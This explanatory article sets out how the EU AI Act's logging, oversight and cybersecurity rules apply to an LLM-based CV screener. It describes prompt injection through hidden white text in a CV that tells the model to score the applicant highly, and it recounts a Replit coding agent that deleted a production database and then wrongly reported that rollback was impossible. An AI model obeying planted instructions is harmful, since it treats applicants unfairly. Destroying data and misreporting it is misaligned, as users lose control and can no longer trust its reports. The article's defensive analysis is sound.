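# Tamper-evident logs, controlled model updates and anomaly detection as cybersecurity measures under the EU AI Act

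## What can be altered in a deployed AI system, and whom the Act regulates

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure from others such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. High-risk systems must, among other things, record events automatically as they run and resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Three technical measures help meet these requirements. A tamper-evident log is a record of the system's operation in which later changes can be detected. Controlled model updates require every change to the deployed system to be authorised, tested and recorded. Anomaly detection automatically searches recorded actions for events that break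 a rule or depart from the expected pattern.

### A CV-screening system and the companies around it

For example, an employer that receives several hundred applications for one post might subscribe to a CV-screening service that another company built and hosts. Applicants upload their CVs through a web form. The service extracts the text, adds the job criteria and a standing set of instructions (the prompt), and sends everything to a third company's large language model. The model returns a score and a short justification. The service then ranks the applicants and shows the list to a recruiter. It uses one software tool to write each applicant's status into the employer's recruitment database and another to e-mail invitations and rejections. The recruiter can change the criteria, move a candidate up or down, and stop a message before it goes out.

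The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text, and the Act's definitions fit these companies fairly well. The company behind the service is the provider because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The third company provides a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own systems.

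Under Article 25, an employer can become a provider without writing any code. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market (though a contract may allocate the duties otherwise) or makes a substantial modification to such a system. It also happens if the employer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department arguably does this when it pastes CVs into a general office chatbot and asks for a ranking.

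The provider is responsible for the whole screening system, but it cannot closely inspect the model it gets from its supplier or stop the supplier from retiring a version. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the two on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added that breaches of this duty can be fined.

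Ownership also determines who supervises. The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, when one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system built on it. In the example the companies are unrelated, so a national market surveillance authority is in charge. If the model supplier bought the provider, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the provider, while an independent employer would stay under its national authority.

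### Why recruitment is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is to serve one of the uses in Annex III. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment and selection, including systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives CV-sorting software as its example for employment. The Commission says it is concerned that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision treated someone unfairly.

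Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, and a human in the loop does not change that purpose. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the same draft, lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the high-risk examples.

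Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task. A CV ranker probably does not qualify, even if its provider argues that ranking merely prepares the recruiter's assessment, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including performance at work, and ranking CVs seems to fit that definition. Splitting the service into a text extractor, a scorer and a mailer and claiming the exemption for each would not help. The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked components as one system where their joint output materially influences an individual decision, and they apply this to agentic systems too, because their components act in linked steps. A calendar tool that books a meeting room after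 the recruiter has decided could be treated separately. The guidelines are still a draft, but these points follow closely from the Act's own text.

### Four points of attack

Someone who wants a different result from the CV screener can alter the inputs, the model and its settings, users' permissions, or the records.

Applicants supply the system's inputs, so any of them can add a sentence to a CV, in white text on a white background, that instructs the model to rate the candidate as outstanding. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the service extracts the hidden sentence with the rest of the text, and language models still sometimes follow instructions in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the system only displayed scores, the damage would be one wrong score, but the model's output also drives an e-mail tool, so a badly designed service might send messages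 that no recruiter wanted.

The settings include the prompt, the cut-off score, the filters, the list of tools, any reference documents the model uses, and the model version. An intruder with a provider engineer's password could add one line to the prompt that lowers the scores of applicants with gaps in employment. People returning from parental leave would then rank a few places lower in every list, but each result would look plausible. The model supplier can cause a similar shift unintentionally by serving a new version under an old name. Tampering can also happen before release. Article 15(5) of the Act mentions poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, which may be part of something the provider bought.

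Permissions matter because the screener has legitimate controls that change outcomes. A recruiter can use these controls, working as designed, to move a friend from fortieth place to third or to rewrite the criteria to suit a favoured candidate.

Altering the records changes what anyone can later find out about a ranking, but not the ranking itself. If a rejected applicant complains of discrimination, the evidence includes the original score, the prompt in use that day and the recruiter's overrides, and most of it is stored on the provider's servers.

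The defence against these acts depends on the rights a person already has in the system. An outsider has none and must exploit a weakness, and the Act's cybersecurity clause covers this case with the phrase "unauthorised third parties". The recruiter is an authorised user, so access control allows each step of the override. The remaining defence is to record the override under the recruiter's name and compare it with what recruiters normally do. On a plain reading, the clause does not cover the recruiter, so other parts of the Act have to, such as the duty to manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

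Concealment by whoever runs the system is the hardest case. The provider's administrators control the storage, the clocks and usually the signing keys, so they can rewrite records undetected unless somebody else holds a copy or a fingerprint of them. One intruder may move through all of these positions in an afternoon, starting with a recruiter's stolen password, then gaining administrator rights and erasing the traces from the log.

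### Hashes, signatures and what they prove

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value of fixed length that a public formula computes from data of any size. Suppose the record of a decision consists of one character, the candidate's rank. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the character 1 gives a value of 64 hexadecimal digits that begins 6b86b273, and the character 2 gives one that begins d4735e3a. In practice, any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct other data that match a given hash. An employer that recorded the hash of a log of several gigabytes in March can therefore check in September whether the log has changed. The employer must have kept the hash where the log's keeper could not reach it, because someone who can edit both can replace the old hash with a new one.

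A digital signature ties a hash to a particular signer. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. In a toy example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash of a new prompt file is 4. The provider raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the server that loads the prompt raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the file's hash. If an intruder has swapped the file and its hash is now 5, the check still gives 4, so the server detects the mismatch and refuses to load the file. Real keys of this type commonly run to more than 600 digits, because anyone could work out the secret key from numbers as small as these.

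A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly these data, but it doesn't prove that the data are true. A provider can delete embarrassing log entries and still produce a valid signature for the rest.

This is why tamper-resistant storage is distinguished from tamper-evident logs. Tamper-resistant storage makes records difficult to alter, for example by refusing to delete anything for six months, but an administrator with enough access to bypass it may leave no trace. If an outside party holds a log's hashes, the log is tamper-evident: altering it may be easy, but the change can be detected. The same administrator could destroy the whole log but could not pass off an altered version as the original. Recovering lost entries still requires a separate copy, and tampering goes unnoticed unless someone checks the log against the hashes. With a structure of hashes called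 a Merkle tree, this check takes little computation.

| Measure | Can prevent | Can detect | Can help repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nothing directly, though it may deter | Edited or deleted entries, if an outsider holds the hashes | Shows which rankings and messages to redo |
| Controlled model updates | Unauthorised changes to the model, prompt, tools or cut-off | A running component that differs from the signed release | Return to the last good version |
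| Anomaly detection | Further harm, if an alert pauses the e-mail tool | Unusual overrides, bursts of messages, sudden shifts in scores | Narrows down when the trouble began |

Tamper-evident logs and controlled updates do not stop the hidden sentence in the CV, because the log records it accurately and the release is the one the provider signed. Only anomaly detection could catch it, and that is unlikely if the applicant asks for a modest improvement. None of the three measures makes a biased ranking fair. If the authorised prompt discriminates, they protect that prompt from tampering too.

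### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not bind the CV screener yet. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The amending act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July. Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Some coverage missed the change, including The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026), which was published a month later and still gave August 2026 as the start for hiring tools.

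According to the regulation's recitals, the duties were postponed because technical standards, common specifications, guidance and the national authorities were not ready. Parliament and Council thought that applying the duties anyway would have raised costs unjustifiably. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, but the rest were still in development with a year to go before the postponed duties apply.

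The delay does not affect the model supplier's own duties. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For now, the Act regulates the model supplier, the company furthest from the applicant, more closely than the two companies that rank and reject people. The requirement for a written agreement between supplier and provider is postponed.

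Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a CV screener already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so later customers of an unchanged system also benefit. A provider that launched in 2026 and keeps replacing prompts, tools and model versions will need a reliable record of those changes to show that its system still qualifies.

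## What the Act requires of logs, updates and monitoring

Most of the Act's rules on logs, changes and monitoring set requirements for the system, and a separate article makes someone responsible for meeting them. Articles 12, 14 and 15, on record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, each begin with the words "High-risk AI systems shall". Article 16(a) then requires the provider to make sure that its system complies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the wording of these articles, so older commentary on them is still usable even where its dates are wrong. The table shows who has which duties, following Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act.

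| Provision | Who owes it | What it requires | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1)–(2) | Provider | A system that can record relevant events automatically | Logs |
| Article 14(4)(a) | Provider | A system whose overseers can detect and address anomalies | Anomaly detection |
| Article 15(1) and (5) | Provider | Appropriate cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter the system | Controlled updates, anomaly detection |
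| Article 17(1)(a) | Provider | Written procedures for managing modifications | Controlled updates |
| Article 26(5) | Employer, as deployer | Monitoring according to the instructions for use, and reports of risks | Anomaly detection |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Supplier of a model with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Security of the model before it reaches the provider |
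| Article 72 | Provider | Continuing collection and analysis of data on performance | Logs, anomaly detection |

### The provider's duties

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but the Act gives little guidance on what is appropriate. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity. The robustness rules also remain insufficiently specified despite the work on standards, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025).

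Measuring accuracy requires a standard for a correct answer, and the legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tasks people give to AI agents have none. Ranking applicants is probably one of these tasks. A provider with no independent standard for a correct ranking can recognise tampering only by comparing the system's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

Article 15(5) requires the system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. For AI-specific vulnerabilities, the provider's solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

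A hidden instruction in a CV clearly falls under this list because it is an input designed to make the model err. The intruder who logs in with an engineer's password and adds a line to the prompt falls outside the list, but the general clause still covers that intruder if using a stolen password counts as exploiting a vulnerability. Counting it that way seems right for a system that accepted the password without a second check.

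Recital 76 gives some support to a broad reading. Recitals are the numbered explanations before a law's articles. They create no duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. This one describes cybersecurity as resilience against malicious third parties who alter AI systems' use, behaviour or performance "or compromise their security properties". It also lists the ordinary computing infrastructure beneath an AI system as a possible target. An outsider who edits the CV screener's log has not changed any ranking, so Article 15(5) alone might not cover the edit. The recital makes it easier to treat the edit as an attack on the system.

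According to the European Commission's *Article 12* web page, the system must technically allow automatic recording of events over its lifetime. Under Article 12(2), it must be able to record events relevant to identifying a risk or a substantial modification, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the employer's monitoring. Apart from some minimum contents for remote biometric identification, the article prescribes no fields or format. However, a log that records every score but no changes to the prompt, the cut-off or the model version would probably fall short, because nobody could use it to tell when the system had been substantially modified.

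Under Article 14(4)(a), the provider must deliver the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to monitor its operation and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The article does not mention automated detection, but some anomalies are hard to notice without it. A recruiter, for example, sees one shortlist at a time. If applicants returning from parental leave have slipped three places across four hundred lists, no recruiter will notice unless the provider calculates the shift and displays it. Logging can support human oversight but cannot satisfy Article 14 by itself, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a technical paper on durable records of AI decisions, states.

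The main provision on updates is Article 17(1)(a), which requires the provider's quality management system to include written procedures for managing modifications to the high-risk system. Article 17(1)(d) adds procedures for testing before, during and after development. Neither point mentions signatures, approval by a second person or a way to restore the previous version. Article 17(2) lets the provider scale these procedures to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour needed for compliance. A company of ten people can therefore write a much shorter procedure than a multinational, but it can't let an engineer edit the live prompt without telling anyone.

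Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the system after the sale. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance, some of it from employers, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. These include Article 15, so the monitoring has to cover security. The provider must base the monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

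Until July, the Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan. The amended Article 72(3) instead requires guidance that includes a template, described as voluntary in recital 41 of the EU's amending act. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt the guidance, three months before the duties start to apply to CV-screening systems, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to build the monitoring.

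### What the employer and the model supplier owe

The employer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system.

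How closely the employer must monitor the system therefore depends a good deal on the provider's instructions. If they call for a weekly review of recruiters' overrides, an employer that skips the review is in breach. If they do not mention overrides, an employer that ignores them probably does not breach Article 26(5). But Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and, where relevant, to explain how employers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

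The model supplier has separate duties, and the strictest apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Under Article 55(1)(d), the supplier of such a model must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the AI Office organised, sets out this duty in more detail. Commitment 6 covers security, with detailed measures in an appendix, and requires signatories to plan for insiders as well as outside attackers. Article 15(5) places no such explicit requirement on the CV-screening provider.

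Under Article 55(2), a supplier may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Only the standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume compliance unless someone shows otherwise. Recital 41 of the amending act confirms that codes of practice do not give this presumption, so *Regulating AI Agents* appears to be wrong in saying that signing the Code does.

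These upstream rules make it less likely that somebody steals or sabotages the model before it reaches the CV screener. They do not protect the provider's own prompt, filters or tools, and they do not apply if the provider chose a smaller model. They also do not help much against unannounced changes. A supplier that serves a new version under an old name has probably not breached Article 55(1)(d), because no attack has taken place.

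The provider may also know too little about the model to judge what a change means. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues studied this problem with a bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), using a CV-screening system built on another company's model. They found that the documentation a supplier owes to downstream providers is only part of what it must prepare for the authorities, and that the Code of Practice leaves most of the gap open. The provider is still responsible for conformity, so it needs a written agreement that requires the supplier to give notice of version changes, and its own monitoring in case the supplier fails to do so.

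### Whether the Act requires tamper-evident logs

No article of the Act uses the words "tamper-evident", and Article 12 does not mention the integrity of logs in any other terms. A vendor or trade article that says Article 12 requires tamper-evident logs goes beyond the text. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a log-signing tool, concedes that Article 12 doesn't use the word "tamper-proof", but argues that if someone can silently alter a company's logs and the company can't show otherwise, "their evidentiary value is zero".

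People without a product to sell tend to claim less. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* presents a design for such records and explicitly makes no claims about legal compliance. Punzi and colleagues broke Articles 9 to 15 and one annex into 94 checklist items, which restate legal requirements, and 488 guiding questions, which help a provider gather evidence. The guiding questions include detecting whether logs have been tampered with.

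There is still a serious argument that the Act implicitly requires providers to protect the integrity of their logs, even though it doesn't say so. Logs must support traceability and checks by authorities, and they cannot do either if somebody can edit them without being detected.

The premise that logs serve traceability and checks by authorities is sound. Traceability is the stated aim of Article 12(2). That article does not list checks by authorities among its purposes, but Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority access to the logs on a reasoned request, so authorities are plainly meant to rely on them.

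An editable log can still be useful. Auditors and courts routinely work with ordinary business records and give them whatever weight they seem to deserve. A plain log is enough for spotting a fault or a slow drift in scores, as long as nobody has a reason to falsify it. Other people's records may also confirm what it contains. A rejected applicant still has the e-mail, the employer's recruitment database shows the applicant's status, and the model supplier's bills show roughly how many requests arrived that day.

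Some entries have no such confirmation, because the provider may be the only party that holds the original score, the prompt in force that morning and the cut-off. In a discrimination complaint, the provider may also be the company under suspicion. For those entries, "zero" is only slightly too low.

Even if all this is correct, it shows only that the provider must protect the log somehow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents receive and use permissions, states that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the architecture open. Cheaper measures than storing hashes with an outside party can go a good way towards such outcomes.

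Access control is the cheapest option. The provider can let the logging software add entries and bar everyone else from writing to the log. This stops recruiters, most engineers and any intruder using their accounts from changing it, but not the administrators who grant the permissions. Write-once storage, which is tamper-resistant, goes further, and some cloud companies offer a setting that even the customer's administrators cannot turn off. An authority would then have to trust the cloud company and check that the setting was on, which seems reasonable to ask of it. The provider could also send the employer a copy of the log every night. These measures don't make tamper evidence pointless, but they make it difficult to call it the only way to comply.

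The Act also ties the level of protection to the circumstances. Article 12(2) requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and Article 15(5) requires security solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A tool that only places targeted job advertisements is high-risk under the same point of Annex III as the CV screener, but few people will dispute a particular placement, so access control and ordinary backups may well be enough. A CV screener affects identifiable people who may complain months later, and its provider has a stake in the outcome. For that system, the same wording supports a measure that can convince an outsider that the logs are unaltered. The provider would also struggle to object to the expense, because computing hashes costs very little, although finding somebody to hold and check them takes some effort.

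The argument from silence also proves too much. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) shows that an intact log can still fail to answer a legal question. Suppose the CV screener's log records that the system sent a rejection at 14:03, but not whether a recruiter had the authority and enough time to stop it. Hashing the log cannot supply the missing information.

Janssen's criterion is that a record can establish such a finding only if it links events to the relevant legal category and contains the relation in question, such as who held authority at that moment. He argues this from worked cases and has designed an experiment with three panels of experts, but has reported no results. If Article 12 implicitly required every property a log might need to settle a dispute, it would require logs to meet Janssen's criterion and much else that Parliament and Council never discussed.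 Janssen does not claim that Article 12 requires his criterion. He thinks a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and that Article 14 is the stronger basis for anything further.

The drafting of the Act also counts against an implied duty, because Parliament and Council listed particular safeguards where they wanted them. Article 4a, on the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias, requires pseudonymisation, strict access controls and documentation of access. Article 12 lists no comparable safeguards, and the 2026 amendment did not add any.

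The Act probably requires the CV-screening provider to protect its logs against undetected editing, to a degree that fits a system with this much influence over people's careers. It does not explicitly require tamper evidence, and a provider with well-run write-once storage would have a credible defence. This could change, because Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, and a harmonised standard on logging, still in draft, may be more specific than the Act.

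### Outsiders and operators

The Act describes attackers as third parties, unauthorised in Article 15(5) and malicious in recital 76. Recital 37 of the European Union's amending act likewise lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk rules address. Tamper evidence helps against outsiders who gain administrator rights, and to that extent Article 15(5) supports it.

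But outside hashes improve on good access control mainly by protecting against the operator, meaning the provider's own administrators or the provider itself. Operators are authorised and are not third parties, so a provider could decline to guard against them and still argue, with some justice, that it had fully met Article 15(5). The case for tamper evidence against operators therefore has to rest on Articles 12, 21 and 73.

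Articles 12 and 21 together rest on the assumption that an authority can learn something from the logs a provider hands over, which is doubtful if the provider could have rewritten them first. Article 73, on serious incidents, comes closest to an explicit rule against such rewriting. The provider itself investigates the incident and, before informing the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It is unclear whether the log counts as part of "the AI system", and the rule does not require any technical means of revealing a forbidden alteration.

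The Act has a similar gap for updates. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a research agenda for investigating AI incidents, treats Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 as preconditions for such investigations. It also finds that the Act points towards a need for model version attestation (proof of which version was running) but does not define it. If an authority asks which prompt and model ranked an applicant in March, the provider has to answer, but the Act does not specify how the provider should prove that its answer is true.

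An authority may thus have to judge a provider on records that the provider created, stored and could have changed. This is the best reason in the Act for making records tamper-evident, but the cybersecurity clause does not cover tampering by the provider itself. The Act's main response to this risk is a fine for misleading the authorities.

### Fines

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of providers' obligations under Article 16 and deployers' obligations under Article 26. It does not list Articles 12, 14 and 15, but a provider whose system fails to meet them breaches Article 16(a). A provider that breaches Article 17 also breaches Article 16(c). Article 17 requires the quality management system to include post-market monitoring under Article 72, so a provider with no monitoring at all breaches Article 17 and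 therefore Article 16(c). Article 99(1) requires each member state to set its own penalties for other breaches.

Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. For a small provider with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is therefore €600,000 rather than €15 million. Help Net Security overlooked the existing rule for small companies when it described the higher-of-the-two formula as applying to all entities.

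Article 99(5) sets a separate, lower fine for giving a national authority or a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses conformity) incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same concession for smaller companies. Handing over an edited log would be a clear case. The wording does not seem to cover a misleading incident report that a provider sends unprompted, though such a report could breach other provisions.

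The two fines can give a provider a financial incentive to edit its log. Suppose an intact log would certainly prove a breach, and the provider with €20 million in turnover would then pay the full €600,000. If the provider edits the log before handing it over, and the authority discovers the edit with probability *p*, the provider risks both fines, €600,000 and €200,000. Its expected cost is then *p* × €800,000, which is less than €600,000 whenever *p* is below 0.75.

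If the provider administers an ordinary log itself, an authority's chance of discovering a competent edit is surely well under three in four. Discovery is close to certain if an outsider holds the hashes and somebody checks them. The calculation overstates the temptation to edit, because it assumes maximum fines and ignores criminal law, damages claims and lost customers. Under Article 99(7), authorities must also consider intent and cooperation when they set the amount. Even so, a fine for misleading an authority deters little if the authority cannot detect that it was misled.

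The other factors in Article 99(7) include the operator's degree of responsibility, taking into account the technical and organisational measures it had in place. A provider could therefore cite its tamper-evident logs in mitigation after a breach, even though no article required it to have them. For public employers, each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined. If the model supplier bought the CV-screening provider, the AI Office would become the supervisor, and Article 75c would let it fine the provider for infringing any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4).

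## Deciding what to record and how long to keep it

Article 12(2) gives the purposes of a log but does not list its contents, so providers must work out what to record, with little official help. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covered only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow. The standard on logging is still a draft. A workable method is to ask, for each purpose, what somebody pursuing it would need to look up.

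| Purpose in Article 12(2) | Events in the CV screener |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks and substantial modifications | Changes to the prompt, cut-off, filters, tools, permissions or model version; failed logins; refused or failed tool calls |
| The provider's post-market monitoring | Every score and rank, including those of rejected applicants; CVs that the service could not read |
| The employer's monitoring | Changes to the job criteria; recruiters' overrides; messages sent, stopped or returned |

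Article 12(3) of the Act sets minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a station with a watch list. The log must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. Under Article 14(5), at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

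That minimum would be a poor template for the CV screener. It includes input data only when the search found a match, but the applicants most likely to complain are the ones the screener passed over. It also omits the software version, which is needed to trace a bad result to a bad update.

### One record, field by field

Suppose that on 6 March 2028 a recruiter opens a ranked list of 212 applicants, of whom the top 20 will get an interview. The recruiter moves one applicant from 23rd to 19th place and releases the invitations. The service then writes this record:

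| Field | Content | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | e-48213; 2028-03-06, 14:03:09 UTC | Did this happen before or after that day's change to the prompt? |
| User | u-5f2c, a pseudonym | What else did this account do that week? |
| Input | Keyed hash of the uploaded CV; keyed hash of the text and job criteria sent to the model | Is the CV the applicant shows us now the one the system scored? |
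| Release | cv-screener 2028.03.1 | Which prompt, filters and model version produced the score? |
| Output | Score 58; rank 23 of 212; cut-off at rank 20; justification, encrypted | What did the system recommend before anyone intervened? |
| Tool call 1 | set_status(A-7731, "invited"); result: saved | Does the employer's database match the decision? |
| Tool call 2 | send_email(A-7731, "interview"); result: accepted by mail server | What did the system send, and did the sending work? |
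| Human override | Rank 23 changed to 19; reason: "relevant volunteer work"; user could stop messages; list opened 13:41, released 14:02 | Did a person with authority decide this, and was there time to think? |
| Previous event | e-47960, the scoring of application A-7731 | What led to this, and is a step missing? |

The input needs two hashes, one of the uploaded file and one of the extracted text, because errors can arise between upload and scoring. Punzi and colleagues treat parsing, the extraction of structured information from a free-form document, as a separate stage, and a difficult one because CVs vary in layout and phrasing. If the file's hash matches the applicant's copy but the extracted text lacks her last two jobs, the fault lies in the parser, not the model. A hash can only confirm a match, so the provider or the employer still has to keep the CV itself somewhere. If the applicant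 has since re-saved her copy, its hash will differ even though the words are the same.

The record contains the output because it may not be possible to reproduce it later. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same input, and the supplier may have retired the version. Even an exact replay would leave some questions unanswered. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, separates the data needed to repeat a decision from the data needed to judge whether the process was appropriate. In his example, a payment scores 0.72 for fraud risk, passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator needs both the score and the threshold to tell whether the model or the rule was at fault. This is why the sample record includes the cut-off at rank 20.

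Solozobov concedes that a trace in his scheme cannot show whether an override was considered or merely ceremonial. The times in the override field help with this. The recruiter had the list open for 21 minutes, or about six seconds per applicant. An investigator could ask about that pace, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since the recruiter may have looked only at the twenty or so people near the cut-off.

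### Recording where the tools run

To use a tool, such as one that e-mails invitations, a language model produces text that names the tool and its arguments. An ordinary program, here called the gateway, reads that text, checks whether the system may use the tool, runs it and passes the result back to the model. The gateway is the right place to record tool calls because it handles both the request and the result. It should write a short entry before it runs the tool and the full record afterwards. If the service crashes in between, the provider can see from the unmatched first entry that an invitation may have been sent.

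A model's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for a record of them. The account may list a message as sent when the mail server refused it, or omit a step because of an instruction hidden in a CV. If someone later asks the model for its reasons, it generates new text that may not describe what happened.

In July 2025, for example, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, while he was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback to an earlier saved state would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible and all database versions were gone, but that "the rollback did work".

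The agent also admitted to the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed publicly. Tom's Hardware quoted it as saying that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and reported that it rated the event 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. But the agent was wrong about the point that mattered most for the next hour's work, and its tone was no different when it was wrong. If its account had been reliable, there would have been no need for the postmortem that Masad promised "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV reported.

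An independent record of tool calls would have listed the commands that reached the database, with times and results. It could also have shown whether the agent had tried a rollback before declaring it impossible. Lemkin would still have had to try the rollback himself, as he did, to learn that it would succeed.

Recording at the gateway requires that the agent's tools cannot write to the log or delete from it, and that every tool call passes through the gateway. The first condition matters most for agents that can run arbitrary commands. If the model supplier runs a tool on its own servers, such as a web search during scoring, the provider records only what the supplier chooses to report. The written agreement between them should therefore cover those calls too.

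### Decisions spread over several agents

The sample record assumes that one system makes one recommendation. A provider might instead use one agent to read the CV, another to compare it with the job criteria, a third to check the employer's diversity policy and a fourth to write the e-mail. Solozobov names three problems with such designs. The first is decision diffusion, which for the CV screener would mean that no single record contains the rejection, because each agent made a small choice that narrowed the next one's options. The second is evidence fragmentation, which could occur if different companies hold the records, use different formats and delete them at different times. The third is responsibility ambiguity, which would mean that when the result is wrong, each company can show that its own agent performed its assigned task.

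Solozobov scored four kinds of system against a decision record with six groups of fields. Systems with fixed rules could fill five of the six by design, and systems of several agents could fill none. The zero is probably too harsh for a provider that runs all its agents itself. Such a provider can give each application one identifier, make every agent pass it on, and record in the "previous event" field which agent's output each step used. Solozobov also based the scores on his own analysis of his scheme and did not test working systems. His concern is much more convincing where agents belong to different companies, because no company can impose an identifier on the others.

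Linking the records does not resolve Janssen's objection that an intact log may still not be enough to answer a legal question. He gives the example of two agents in a financial firm. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. If both do so, a log of actions shows two permitted events. The firm has broken the law only if information from the documents reached the message, and the log does not show where the message's contents came from.

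A similar problem arises in recruitment, where one agent may read the form on which applicants state a disability, so that it can arrange an accessible interview room, while another writes the summary that the scorer uses. To find out whether the disability influenced the score, an investigator needs a label marking the form as sensitive data and a record of which inputs went into the summary. The provider can add both at the gateway with little effort. If both agents share one working memory, though, the record can show only that the form was available to the scorer, because logs cannot trace a fact through a model's internal processing. Janssen accepts this limit and predicts that logging more events without such labels and links will bring less and less benefit, which seems likely. Providers therefore have reason to improve the fields in each record before they increase the number of records.

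### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, such as logs, and records *about* it, such as specifications and risk assessments. The Act's retention periods roughly follow this distinction.

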